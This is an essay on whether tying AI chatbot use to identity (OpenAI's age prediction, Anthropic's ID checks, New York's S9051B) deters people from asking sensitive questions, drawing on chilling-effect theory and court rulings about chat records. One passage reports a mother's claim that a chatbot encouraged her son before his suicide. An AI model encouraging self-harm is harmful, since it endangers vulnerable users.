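# Does Tying AI Use to Identity Deter People from Seeking Sensitive Help?

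## How AI services learn who is asking

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from something lawful because they fear the consequences of being watched, identified or punished. Lawyers first used the phrase about speech, but it also applies to asking questions. Hundreds of millions of people now put questions to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, some of them sensitive. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation Rand in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had asked chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

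Sensitive help-seeking means asking a lawful question whose exposure could harm the asker. A woman in a state that bans abortion asks how much bleeding is normal after a miscarriage. A man who missed a court date asks whether the police will arrest him if he turns up now. A hospital nurse who has seen bills for treatments that no patient received asks how to report them and keep her job. Each faces danger from one particular party finding out, which is a prosecutor for the woman, the police for the man and her employer for the nurse.

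Identity linkage is any arrangement that lets a provider or third party connect a question asked of an AI system to a particular person. It became much more common in 2026. OpenAI began predicting its users' ages, Anthropic added identity documents and face scans to its privacy policy, and New York required providers to check users' ages before offering certain chatbot features. Whether any of this deters people from asking is an empirical question, and the answer likely depends on which pieces of information are linked. For example, a company may know a user's age but not their name, or may have a name that nobody has connected to a conversation.

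### Degrees of linkage

Some chatbots answer people who have no account. The provider then has no name, but it still receives an IP address (the number that marks a connection to the internet), the type of device and browser, the time zone, and cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning browser). An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists all of these, along with a location derived from the IP address. A chatbot company cannot usually turn an IP address into a name. The internet service provider often can, because it knows which subscriber had the address at a given minute, and a court can order it to identify that subscriber. The subscriber is whoever pays for the connection, who may be a parent, a landlord or a café owner rather than the person who used the chatbot. Users also reveal their own names. A woman who uploads a photograph of her lab results, for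 example, has probably given the company her name even if the sign-up page didn't ask for it.

An account gives the service an email address, often a phone number, and whatever name the user typed. It also links the user's questions over time, so a question about bleeding in March and one about travel in May are stored under the same identifier. An email address can be a pseudonym, but a phone number is harder to disguise because in many countries the seller of a SIM card must record who bought it. The email provider and the phone carrier can each help an investigator identify the person behind the account. Anyone who knows the password or picks up the unlocked phone, such as a partner or relative, can read the whole history.

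Paying for a subscription ties the user's chatbot account to a card or bank account, and banks check their customers' identities. The bank, and a spouse who shares the bank statement, can see that the customer pays for a chatbot but not what the customer asks it.

Estimating age from behaviour doesn't add a name to the account. The provider's software assigns the account to an age group based on how the person uses the service, including the content of their conversations. The provider stores this estimate with the account, so an investigator who obtained the account record could obtain it too, though it would reveal little about who the user is beyond what an email address already does.

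Unlike the other methods, an identity document with a selfie provides a government-verified legal name and a matching face. Providers tend to outsource this check to a specialist company. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, which means a second business holds part of the record and can itself receive a court order or have its data breached.

An account issued by an employer already identifies its user. The website ConductAtlas compares the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the January version, a business customer was the "controller" of the data on accounts it gave its staff, which means that the employer, not Anthropic, set the rules for handling it. The July version warns people who sign up on their own that if they use an email address belonging to their employer, Anthropic may link the account to the employer's enterprise account. For the nurse this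 is the worst link, because the employer she fears may control the record, even though nobody has asked to see her passport. Stronger proof of identity therefore does not always mean greater danger to the person asking.

### Age prediction at OpenAI

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from estimating it by behaviour or face to checking an identity document. OpenAI uses several of these methods in sequence. On 20 January 2026, the company announced that it was rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the purpose is to give teenagers the right safeguards and to "treat adults like adults".

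OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gives examples of the signals used to predict a person's age: the general topics they talk about, how and when they use the account, including the time of day, and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change later. If the system predicts that a user is a minor, the account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which may reduce content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and material promoting extreme dieting. An adult whose account is moved can generally keep using the teen version or prove their age.

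To verify their age with OpenAI, users give the verification company Persona a live selfie, a government document, or both, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. People who don't want software to analyze the topics of their chats for this purpose must therefore submit a face scan or an identity document to stop it. Some users may also get a separate notice requiring them to verify by a deadline.

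TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults mistakenly stuck in the teenage version of ChatGPT. Many were annoyed less by the extra click than by having to hand over more personal details to correct the error. The article shows that misclassification happens but gives no error rate.

### Identity checks at Anthropic

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June 2026, effective 8 July. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it applies only to consumer accounts, not business plans. Under a new heading, "Verification Data", the policy allows the company to ask users in certain circumstances to confirm their age or identity. ConductAtlas reproduces the list of data Anthropic may then collect: an image of the user's identity document and the details on it, including the document number and date of birth; a photograph or video of the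 user; templates of facial geometry; and the result of the check.

Most users may not face an identity check. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes the checks as aimed at accounts the company has flagged. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* is less specific. It says the company is introducing checks for "a few use cases", and that a prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A user could not tell from this whether a given question is likely to trigger a request for a passport.

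Anthropic's check requires a physical government document and may also require a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital documents such as mobile driving licences. Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic keeps no copy on its own systems, but it can open the verification record on Persona's platform when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. OpenAI, by contrast, promises not to receive the document. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps the record, but its help page does not specify a number of days. The company promises not to train its models on identity data and not to share that data except in response to valid legal process.

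The same revision reworded the terms on disclosure to authorities, which cover chats as well as documents. According to ConductAtlas, the January policy already allowed disclosure in response to government requests and to protect health and safety. The July policy refers more narrowly to "an enforceable governmental request", but it also permits sharing when Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity. This could allow police referrals, which are reports a provider makes to police on its own initiative.

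### New York's S9051B

In New York the push comes from the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", not only products sold as companions. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude appear to fit this definition. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reads it the same way but found no ruling or regulation that applies it to a named product.

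The law exempts three kinds of system. Customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Systems that a business uses internally or for its employees' productivity are exempt even if they can, so the law probably would not cover the nurse's hospital account.

The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. An operator may offer them to a user in New York only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to establish this. It must therefore withhold them from adults it has not checked, just as it must from children. Yanes reports that companies must verify users' ages, which slightly overstates the requirement, because a company that removed all twelve features for everyone in the state would not need to check anyone's age.

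Removing them would be hard, though. They include flattery, outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, any suggestion that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and content that facilitates self-harm or unlawful drug use. Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious company has a reason to check ages and avoid disputes over what is prohibited.

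The most important item on the list for sensitive help-seeking restricts memory. Without an age check, a chatbot may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The woman who asked about bleeding on Monday could ask again on Wednesday, but she would have to explain everything from the start. The list does not forbid answering medical or legal questions as such. An adult whose age has not been checked loses continuity and some warmth, which may matter a good deal to someone in distress but very little to someone asking about a court date.

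At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. The New York State Senate text restricts only the use of such information, not its storage.

Until the attorney general's regulations take effect, an operator must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either not rely on government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Press reports generally mention only the first of these alternatives. A face scan by the operator would satisfy the clause, although it is far from anonymous, and so would a passport check by an outside firm that tells the operator only that the user is an adult. A user's own declaration counts as a check if they say they are a minor, but not if they say they are an adult.

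These stopgap terms may last less than a month. The bill refers to the regulations under an earlier state law on social media feeds, the SAFE for Kids Act, which take effect on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, companies must offer at least one method that needs no government document, and an accredited tester must certify every method each year. A method may wrongly pass as adults no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 and 15% of 17-year-olds, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). A system tuned to let few 17-year-olds through will tend to stop more young adults and ask them for better proof.

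Under the New York State Senate text, operators may use information collected for an age check only for that check, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless state or federal law requires them to keep it. According to Inside Privacy, the social media regulations require records of the attempt, the method that succeeded, the date and the user's age status to be kept for at least five years. It is unsettled whether this requirement also applies to chatbot operators. If it does, operators would have to delete a passport image but keep a record that the user passed a check on a certain date. The deletion rule does not cover users' conversations with the chatbot.

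### Age, name and conversation

Providers and lawmakers give three main reasons for wanting to know more about users, and each requires a different amount of information. The reason they press hardest is the protection of minors. New York Governor Hochul read out a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot that, she said, had encouraged him. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI the same month, alleging harm to children and deception of adults. Yet protecting minors requires knowing only whether each user is over 18, not the user's name.

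Stopping abuse requires somewhat more information about users. Anthropic cites preventing abuse and enforcing its usage policies as reasons for verifying identity. Someone whose account the company has closed can open another with a new email address in a minute, but cannot get a new passport so easily. To keep that person out, the provider has to recognise them when they return, which does not necessarily require knowing their name. Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials, tokens that prove a fact about their holder without revealing who the holder is, partly for such problems.

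Of the reasons for identifying users, only accountability requires linking a person's name to their conversations. Without that link, no one can hold the person responsible for what they did with a chatbot. Anthropic opens its help page with the claim that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it".

Current practice falls between these points. When an adult shows Persona a passport to leave ChatGPT's teenage version, Persona keeps the name for up to a week, while OpenAI has the conversations and a date of birth. After an Anthropic check, the name also stays with Persona, but Anthropic can look it up and could then decide to link it to a conversation. In both cases, the separation may give little privacy to paying customers, because their cards had already tied their accounts to a name.

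How much linking chats to a person can reveal also depends on how long companies keep the chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, starting from the versions in force in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The data could include health and biometric information that users had disclosed and files they had uploaded. Most of the companies let users opt out of training, but others did not. To find the terms, King and colleagues had to follow links between documents, at least six of them for OpenAI. Their study covers what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do, and some of the terms have changed since.

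Under terms Anthropic revised in 2025, users who let the company train on their chats also agree to have that data kept for five years. The company still trains on any conversation it flags for safety review, even if the user has opted out. If someone asked about an overdose at nineteen and first had to verify their identity at twenty-three, the question could still be on file, under an account that now had a verified name.

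## Theory: why a lawful question might go unasked

Someone who knows that a question may stay on file under her name has a reason not to ask it, even when asking is legal. Scholars disagree about why she holds back. Lawyers usually say that she weighs the risk. Psychologists say that she feels uncomfortable being watched, or drawn to do what others do, without calculating anything. The difference matters because lowering the risk should reassure someone who is weighing it but may not help someone who simply feels uneasy.

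### Fear of a mistake

American lawyers still start from the account in Schauer (1978), *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. Schauer accepted that laws exist partly to deter people from breaking them, but he was concerned that courts make mistakes. A person may know that what she plans to do is lawful and still fear that a court will find otherwise, because rules are imprecise and the people who apply them are fallible. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney's summary of the argument in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) adds that the cost of fighting a claim deters people along with the punishment itself. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in the libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It worried that critics of officials would keep quiet even about true things, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

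Schauer wrote about speech, but a question can lead to the same kind of mistake. A prosecutor could take the woman's question about bleeding after a miscarriage as a sign of an illegal abortion. He can do little about it unless he has her name, which would let him open an investigation.

The harm people fear can come from outside the courts. Many people with a sensitive question fear an employer or a husband more than the state. In articles from 2006 and 2007, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove extended the argument to damaged reputations, identity theft and the fear of ending up on a watch list. Youn (2013) discusses a US case in which petition signers argued that disclosing their names would expose them to retaliation by private citizens and deter them from taking part.

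### A rule for asking

Schauer called the theory of chilling effects "just a branch of decision theory", the study of how a rational person chooses when the outcome is uncertain. One can write his reasoning as a rule. A person asks if

B > pC + s

Here B is what she gains by asking the chatbot instead of using her next-best source, p is the chance of exposure as she perceives it, and C is the harm exposure would do her. Her expected harm is therefore pC. The last term, s, is the discomfort of being known to whoever holds the record. She feels it whether or not anything bad happens, so p does not multiply it. The terms p and C come from Schauer's argument, and s covers the psychological theories.

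In a hypothetical case, a nurse's doctor prescribed her opioid painkillers after a back injury. She has never exceeded the dose or taken anything from the ward, but she now falls ill whenever she tries to stop. She wants to ask a chatbot how people taper off safely and whether seeking treatment could affect her licence. If her employer found out, it might wrongly suspect her of stealing drugs. The figures below are invented and put everything in dollars for simplicity.

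| | No account | Verified account |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from asking (B) | $200 | $200 |
| Perceived chance of exposure (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of exposure (C) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected cost (pC) | $50 | $500 |
| Discomfort (s) | $20 | $60 |
| Total cost (pC + s) | $70 | $560 |
| Does she ask? | Yes | No |

With the verified account, she thinks there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will find out, but she doesn't ask, because the remaining 0.1% puts her career at risk. At that level of discomfort, she would ask only if she thought the chance of exposure was below about 1 in 3,600. Suppose a man wants to ask about hair loss, and exposure would cost him $500 worth of embarrassment. With the same probabilities and the same gain from asking, verification raises his expected cost from five cents to fifty, which is still too little to stop him from asking.

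The result depends heavily on the assumption that verification makes exposure seem ten times more likely. If the nurse already pays for the chatbot with her own card, she may think her name is attached to her chats anyway, so a passport check would change little. But p is her own estimate, and she has almost nothing to base it on. A company that does not explain when it checks identity or reports users to the police may frighten people whose questions would never have led to either. The result also depends on attitudes to risk. Under the rule, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000 is no worse than a certain loss of $500. Many people would pay more than that to protect their livelihood, while others treat such a small chance as zero.

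B depends on what else is available. If the nurse's hospital offers a confidential treatment programme that she trusts, the chatbot may be worth only $50 more to her than the programme. She doesn't use the chatbot even without an account, and she loses very little. If she lives far from any clinic and her only doctor plays golf with her manager, B might be $2,000, and she asks even from a verified account and bears the added risk and discomfort. The number of questions people stop asking is therefore a poor measure of the harm. The alternatives also carry risks. A doctor keeps notes under her name and a search engine may log her queries, and the more exposed she feels using them, the more the chatbot is worth to her.

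In the original example, verification costs the nurse $130, the difference between the $200 gain and the $70 cost she would have accepted. That figure counts only her own interests. Her patients also benefit if she gets good advice before her next shift, but she may not consider them when deciding whether to type the question.

### The feeling of being watched

People may hold back even when they don't expect any particular harm. In 1975, the American psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo reported an experiment on surveillance and freedom of speech. According to Hacking With Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), White and Zimbardo were interested in how people under surveillance give up some of their individuality and inhibit what they express so that they stand out less.

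On this view, a name could matter even if it added nothing to the risk. The nurse may trust the company completely and still dislike having her question stored beside her passport photograph. In the decision rule, s rises while p stays the same.

White and Zimbardo also considered reactance, the unpleasant state people experience when they think someone has threatened or taken away one of their freedoms. Reactance can work against deterrence, since an adult who resents an age check might ask the question out of defiance or take it to a service that doesn't check. Penney lists a later article by the two psychologists, about opinions on marijuana, among the early studies that found surveillance had a chilling effect. However, people may feel much less conspicuous asking a machine for help in private than voicing an opinion.

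In *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022) model how people respond to dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection, storage and analysis of their digital traces by companies or states. In their model, a person who becomes more conscious of dataveillance starts to think that an activity is more likely to have bad consequences for her. She then views the activity less favourably and intends to do less of it. They base these steps on the theory of planned behaviour, a standard psychological model in which a person's intentions depend on her attitude to an action, what she thinks others expect of her, and how much control she believes she has.

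The model helps explain how the nurse estimates p. She has no statistics on how often chat records reach employers, so she relies on her sense of being tracked, which can change overnight after news of a data leak. Büchi and colleagues call such events "salience shocks" and hypothesise that a series of them gradually reduces free communication in a society. A request for an identity document might act as a small salience shock, especially if it appears just as someone is about to ask about an overdose.

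People would react differently to identity checks. Kappeler, Festic and Latzer (2023), in *Dataveillance imaginaries and their role in chilling effects online*, interviewed internet users and found that people held back when they distrusted the companies, knew more about how tracking works, or valued privacy highly. Some avoided searching for information, while others used privacy tools or changed nothing. If chatbot users are similar, identity checks would deter the well-informed and the suspicious more than people who face the same danger but haven't thought about it.

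### Penney's conformity theory

Penney thinks lawyers have misunderstood why people hold back. In *Chilling Effects* (2025), a book that develops his earlier article, he proposes that chilling effects are a form of social conformity. When people are unsure how to act, or know that someone is watching, they look to what others do and follow the norm.

His article supports this with an experiment from the 1930s, in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but an optical illusion made it seem to move. People's answers varied widely when they were alone but converged in groups of three, and people kept to their group's answer when they later judged the light by themselves. That last result is the most relevant to chatbots, because people usually consult them alone.

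A nurse who behaves this way acts on a sense that respectable nurses don't tell a company that knows their name about an opioid problem, rather than on an estimate of probabilities. She closes the window or asks a tamer question. Penney stresses that chilling effects change what people say as well as silencing them. Helen Norton similarly argues in *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, that speakers who fear punishment often express themselves less, or differently. The nurse might pretend to be asking on behalf of a patient. She could then receive a tapering plan meant for someone under medical supervision and follow it at home unsupervised.

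In an interview, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney names four factors that make a chill stronger: observation, uncertainty, how personally a threat targets someone, and the power of whoever is behind it. He says that more personal threats have greater effects, and he expects an ordinary statute to have one of the weakest. A law like New York's might therefore deter few people when it takes effect, while a message telling one user that the company has flagged her account might deter her a great deal.

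In the interview, Penney also cites research by Sarah Brayne and says that people who have been through the criminal justice system may avoid social services or counsellors because they fear their records will follow them. The man who missed a court date could have the same fear about a chatbot that requires his driving licence.

Penney's case against the deterrence account rests largely on research into crime. People rarely know the law in detail, they often don't weigh risks and benefits, and one review he cites described the deterrent effect of punishment as "modest to negligible". This evidence may not apply to asking questions. Someone about to commit a robbery often wants the money badly and may be acting in haste, whereas abandoning a question takes no effort, so even a weak threat might easily keep someone from asking.

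Penney also points to his own study of Wikipedia, in which readers avoided articles related to terrorism after the 2013 surveillance revelations, although reading them was legal. He acknowledges that Solove's broader theory can explain this, since readers may have feared being put on a watch list. So the study counts against the idea that only fear of prosecution deters people, but not against the decision rule, because C can be any kind of harm. The rule requires only that people become more reluctant as the danger grows and more willing as the answer becomes more valuable, not that they calculate either one.

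Conformity theory has weaknesses too. Some of its support comes from studies in which a picture of eyes made people behave better, and later analyses have cast doubt on that effect, at least for generosity. Penney cites other work that supports the effect, particularly for antisocial behaviour. The theory also can't predict what the nurse will do unless we know which group she has in mind. In the interview with Hendrix, Penney explains that people conform to the group they identify with, so someone whose group is abusive may become more abusive under pressure. If the nurse thinks of an online community where nurses discuss addiction openly, conformity might even encourage her to ask.

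In *Book review*, Chen (2026) accepts the book's theory, objecting only that it draws too heavily on American cases. This matters for a theory based on social norms, because a chatbot's request for an identity card may seem much less unusual in a country where people routinely show one to buy a SIM card.

### Why people might ask anyway

Good evidence shows that people confide in machines. In *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996), Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith surveyed more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. Respondents were more likely to admit using illegal drugs when they entered their answers into a computer themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that it was automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it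 was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more intensely.

These findings suggest that s is low for chatbots, which would help explain why people bring them sensitive questions. But both experiments varied whether a human was listening at the time, and neither varied whether the record carried a name. If people mainly dislike watching someone's face as they admit to something, verification should make little difference, because the chatbot still has no face. If they relax because they believe nobody will ever know, verification removes their reason for relaxing.

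A second reason for doubt is the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but give it away for small rewards. A survey in which users say identity checks would stop them from asking about their health may therefore overstate how often they would actually hold back. Penney thinks there are reasons to question the paradox, and the decision rule suggests one. Much of the evidence comes from shopping and social media, where exposure does most people little harm. Someone who shares a record of her grocery purchases for a discount can consistently refuse to link her name to a question about opioids.

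Timing may be a bigger problem for the rule. The nurse gets her answer within seconds, but any harm would come months later, if at all. At three in the morning, sick and frightened, she may not think about her licence. People might therefore ask urgent questions despite an identity check that would deter them on a calm afternoon.

How much people value anonymity also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the named card gave up $2 to switch. By analogy, adding identity checks to a chatbot that people already use anonymously might deter more of them than requiring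 names from the start.

### Who, how long, and whether anonymity helps

The accounts lead to different expectations about what identity linkage would do.

| Explanation | Who holds back | For how long | Would anonymity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | People with a lot to lose, especially if they have a reasonable alternative | Until they think the risk has fallen | Yes, if they believe in it |
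| Individuation | Anyone who feels singled out, even with little to lose | While the feeling lasts | Yes, perhaps even a pseudonym |
| Dataveillance | People who are most conscious of tracking | Longer with each new scandal | Only if it changes how watched they feel |
| Conformity | People whose question seems shameful or unusual, or who feel personally targeted | Possibly after the threat has gone | Partly, because the norm remains |
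| Ease with machines and the privacy paradox | Few people | Briefly, until habit returns | Very little |

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing people with equally embarrassing questions but different amounts to lose. Deterrence implies that a nurse would hold back more than a retired person with the same opioid problem, because only the nurse has a licence to protect. If the two held back equally, discomfort or social norms would be the better explanation.

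If a chatbot introduces identity checks and a year passes with no reports of harm to users, people who were weighing the risk should lower their estimate of p and start asking again. Those who have come to see certain questions as improper might still not ask, just as Sherif's participants kept to the group's answer when they later answered alone.

Most of the accounts depend on what users believe about their anonymity, which can differ from the technical facts. A company that accepted an anonymous credential instead of a name would lower the true chance of exposure. But if the nurse has to scan her passport to get the credential and doesn't understand how it works, her estimate of p may go up.

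## Court and police records: when chats are used against the people who wrote them

The nurse can only guess at her chance of exposure, but records could improve her guess. Court files, a company's letter to a government and the counts that providers publish describe cases in which other people read what someone had typed into a chatbot. In some of these cases, it made no difference whether the provider knew the user's name.

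### The documents in Bradley Heppner's house

In October 2025 a federal grand jury in New York indicted Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents arrested him in early November, searched his home under a warrant, and seized papers and electronic devices. The seized material included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, which he had produced after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. They outlined his defence strategy and the arguments he might make about the facts and the law.

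Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain conversations, such as those between client and lawyer, out of evidence. They argued that he had typed in things he learned from them, that he made the documents to talk to them, and that he later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge ruled. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled for the government. He knew of no earlier case on whether privilege covers a person's exchanges with a public AI service about a pending criminal investigation.

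Attorney-client privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, is confidential, and is for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed to meet at least two of these requirements. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

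Rakoff thought the third element was a closer call. Heppner said he had used Claude to talk to his lawyers, but they conceded that they had not told him to. The issue was therefore whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. In a footnote, Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege. A defendant who pastes his lawyer's letter into a chatbot to have it explained in plain English could lose the privilege in the same way.

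Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff read it narrowly, as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers admitted that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. Another judge in the same district had earlier held that the doctrine is not limited to work done by lawyers or at their direction, but Rakoff said he disagreed.

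The ruling leaves several questions open. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an expert acting as a lawyer's agent, whom privilege can cover. A service that promised by contract not to train on chats or disclose them might also count as confidential, though the chatbot still would not be a lawyer. Because Heppner didn't challenge the search warrant, Rakoff had no reason to decide what the police need before they can take someone's chats.

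Taking Heppner's name off his Anthropic account would not have protected him, because the agents found the documents in his home. The same applies to anyone whose phone the police open. In a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers says people can generally refuse a phone search unless the police have a warrant, but most consent. The man who missed a court date might therefore protect himself better by deleting the chat or declining to unlock his phone than by avoiding an identity check.

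### Civil courts after Heppner

On the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reached a different result. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), a woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT to prepare it. The companies she was suing demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, but Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make her hand it over. The federal rules protect material that a party prepares for litigation, even if the party has no lawyer. She would lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Patti reasoned that typing it into ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs are "tools, not persons".

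In the same order, Patti required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, so her opponents could obtain what she had told them but not what she had told ChatGPT. Replacing a chatbot with a therapist therefore does not always make it harder for legal opponents to obtain what a person has said.

*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that three more civil courts had protected litigants' AI-assisted work by June 2026. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado protected a litigant's analysis but ordered the plaintiff to name any AI platform that had received confidential information. *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) describes a Texas judge who read a company's ChatGPT conversations privately before deciding that using the tool had not waived protection. He still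 ordered the company to hand over the pages that were not genuine preparation for the case.

The New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, bears most directly on identity linkage. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for their opponent's entire ChatGPT account. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena, writing that it is "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using such tools.

Lawyers disagree about how far these decisions conflict. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split, while Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* an outlier that civil courts have confined to its facts. They write that all four civil decisions distinguish *Heppner*, but Patti's order does not mention the case and came a week before Rakoff's written reasons.

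The disagreement matters little for most sensitive questions, because work-product protection covers only preparation for litigation. It would not cover the woman asking about bleeding after a miscarriage or the nurse asking how to taper off opioids. The man with the missed court date might have a claim, but his case is criminal, and the only criminal case among these five rulings went against the user.

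An opponent also has to find the right account. In *Civil user data requests*, OpenAI asks litigants to identify it by something like an email address, and warns that a name, phone number or IP address alone may not be enough. An employer who wanted the nurse's chats would have trouble getting them if she had signed up with an email address the employer didn't know. If providers kept searchable records of verified names, that obstacle could disappear.

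### Twenty million conversations

Courts can also order AI companies to hand over chats by people who have nothing to do with a case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. To see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, they first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and eventually agreed to 20 million. OpenAI planned to search the sample and hand over only what was relevant, but the publishers asked for all of it. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in de-identified form.

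In its objection, OpenAI (2025) noted the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were potentially relevant. The company argued that people used ChatGPT to ask about their immigration status, manage their finances and write intimate letters. It also cited an opinion that disclosure "will destroy the candid relationship that makes A.I. useful" for mental health, legal and financial problems. OpenAI was predicting a chilling effect rather than measuring one, and it had its own reasons for keeping the logs from an opponent.

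Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected the argument that the order would invade users' privacy. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he relied on three safeguards: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order limiting who could see the logs. He also reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls had been secretly recorded. Six weeks later, Rakoff cited that reasoning against Heppner.

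In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Unlike in Heppner's case, separating names from conversations protected people here. How much it protects them depends on how well the software removes what users type about themselves, such as a name on a lab report or the details of an unusual illness. The publishers wanted evidence about OpenAI, not about its users, and none of these court papers describes anyone using the logs against a person who wrote them.

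### Health records and search warrants

In the United States, special legal protection for medical information comes mainly from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds hospitals, doctors' offices and certain other organisations, but not usually chatbot companies. A medical question typed into a chatbot therefore usually lacks the protection many people assume it has. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that patients who upload their records to a chatbot are sending them to a third party outside the statute. The records are then protected mostly by the company's own terms, which can change, though state privacy laws, contract law and fraud law may also help. About a quarter of Americans say they have used chatbots for medical advice, and in January 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that invites users to upload their medical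 records.

Medical confidentiality also has limits. HIPAA allows doctors to disclose information to avert a serious and imminent threat, and courts can order patients to release their records, as Patti did. But law and professional rules require doctors to keep patients' information confidential, while chatbot companies largely set their own confidentiality rules.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, already protects AI chats just as it protects letters and emails. Under this reading, police need a warrant that is based on probable cause and describes what they are looking for. EFF says that without such protection people would be "chilled" in seeking help, for example when asking about abortion pills or how to leave an abusive relationship. It offers no data on how many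 would stop asking.

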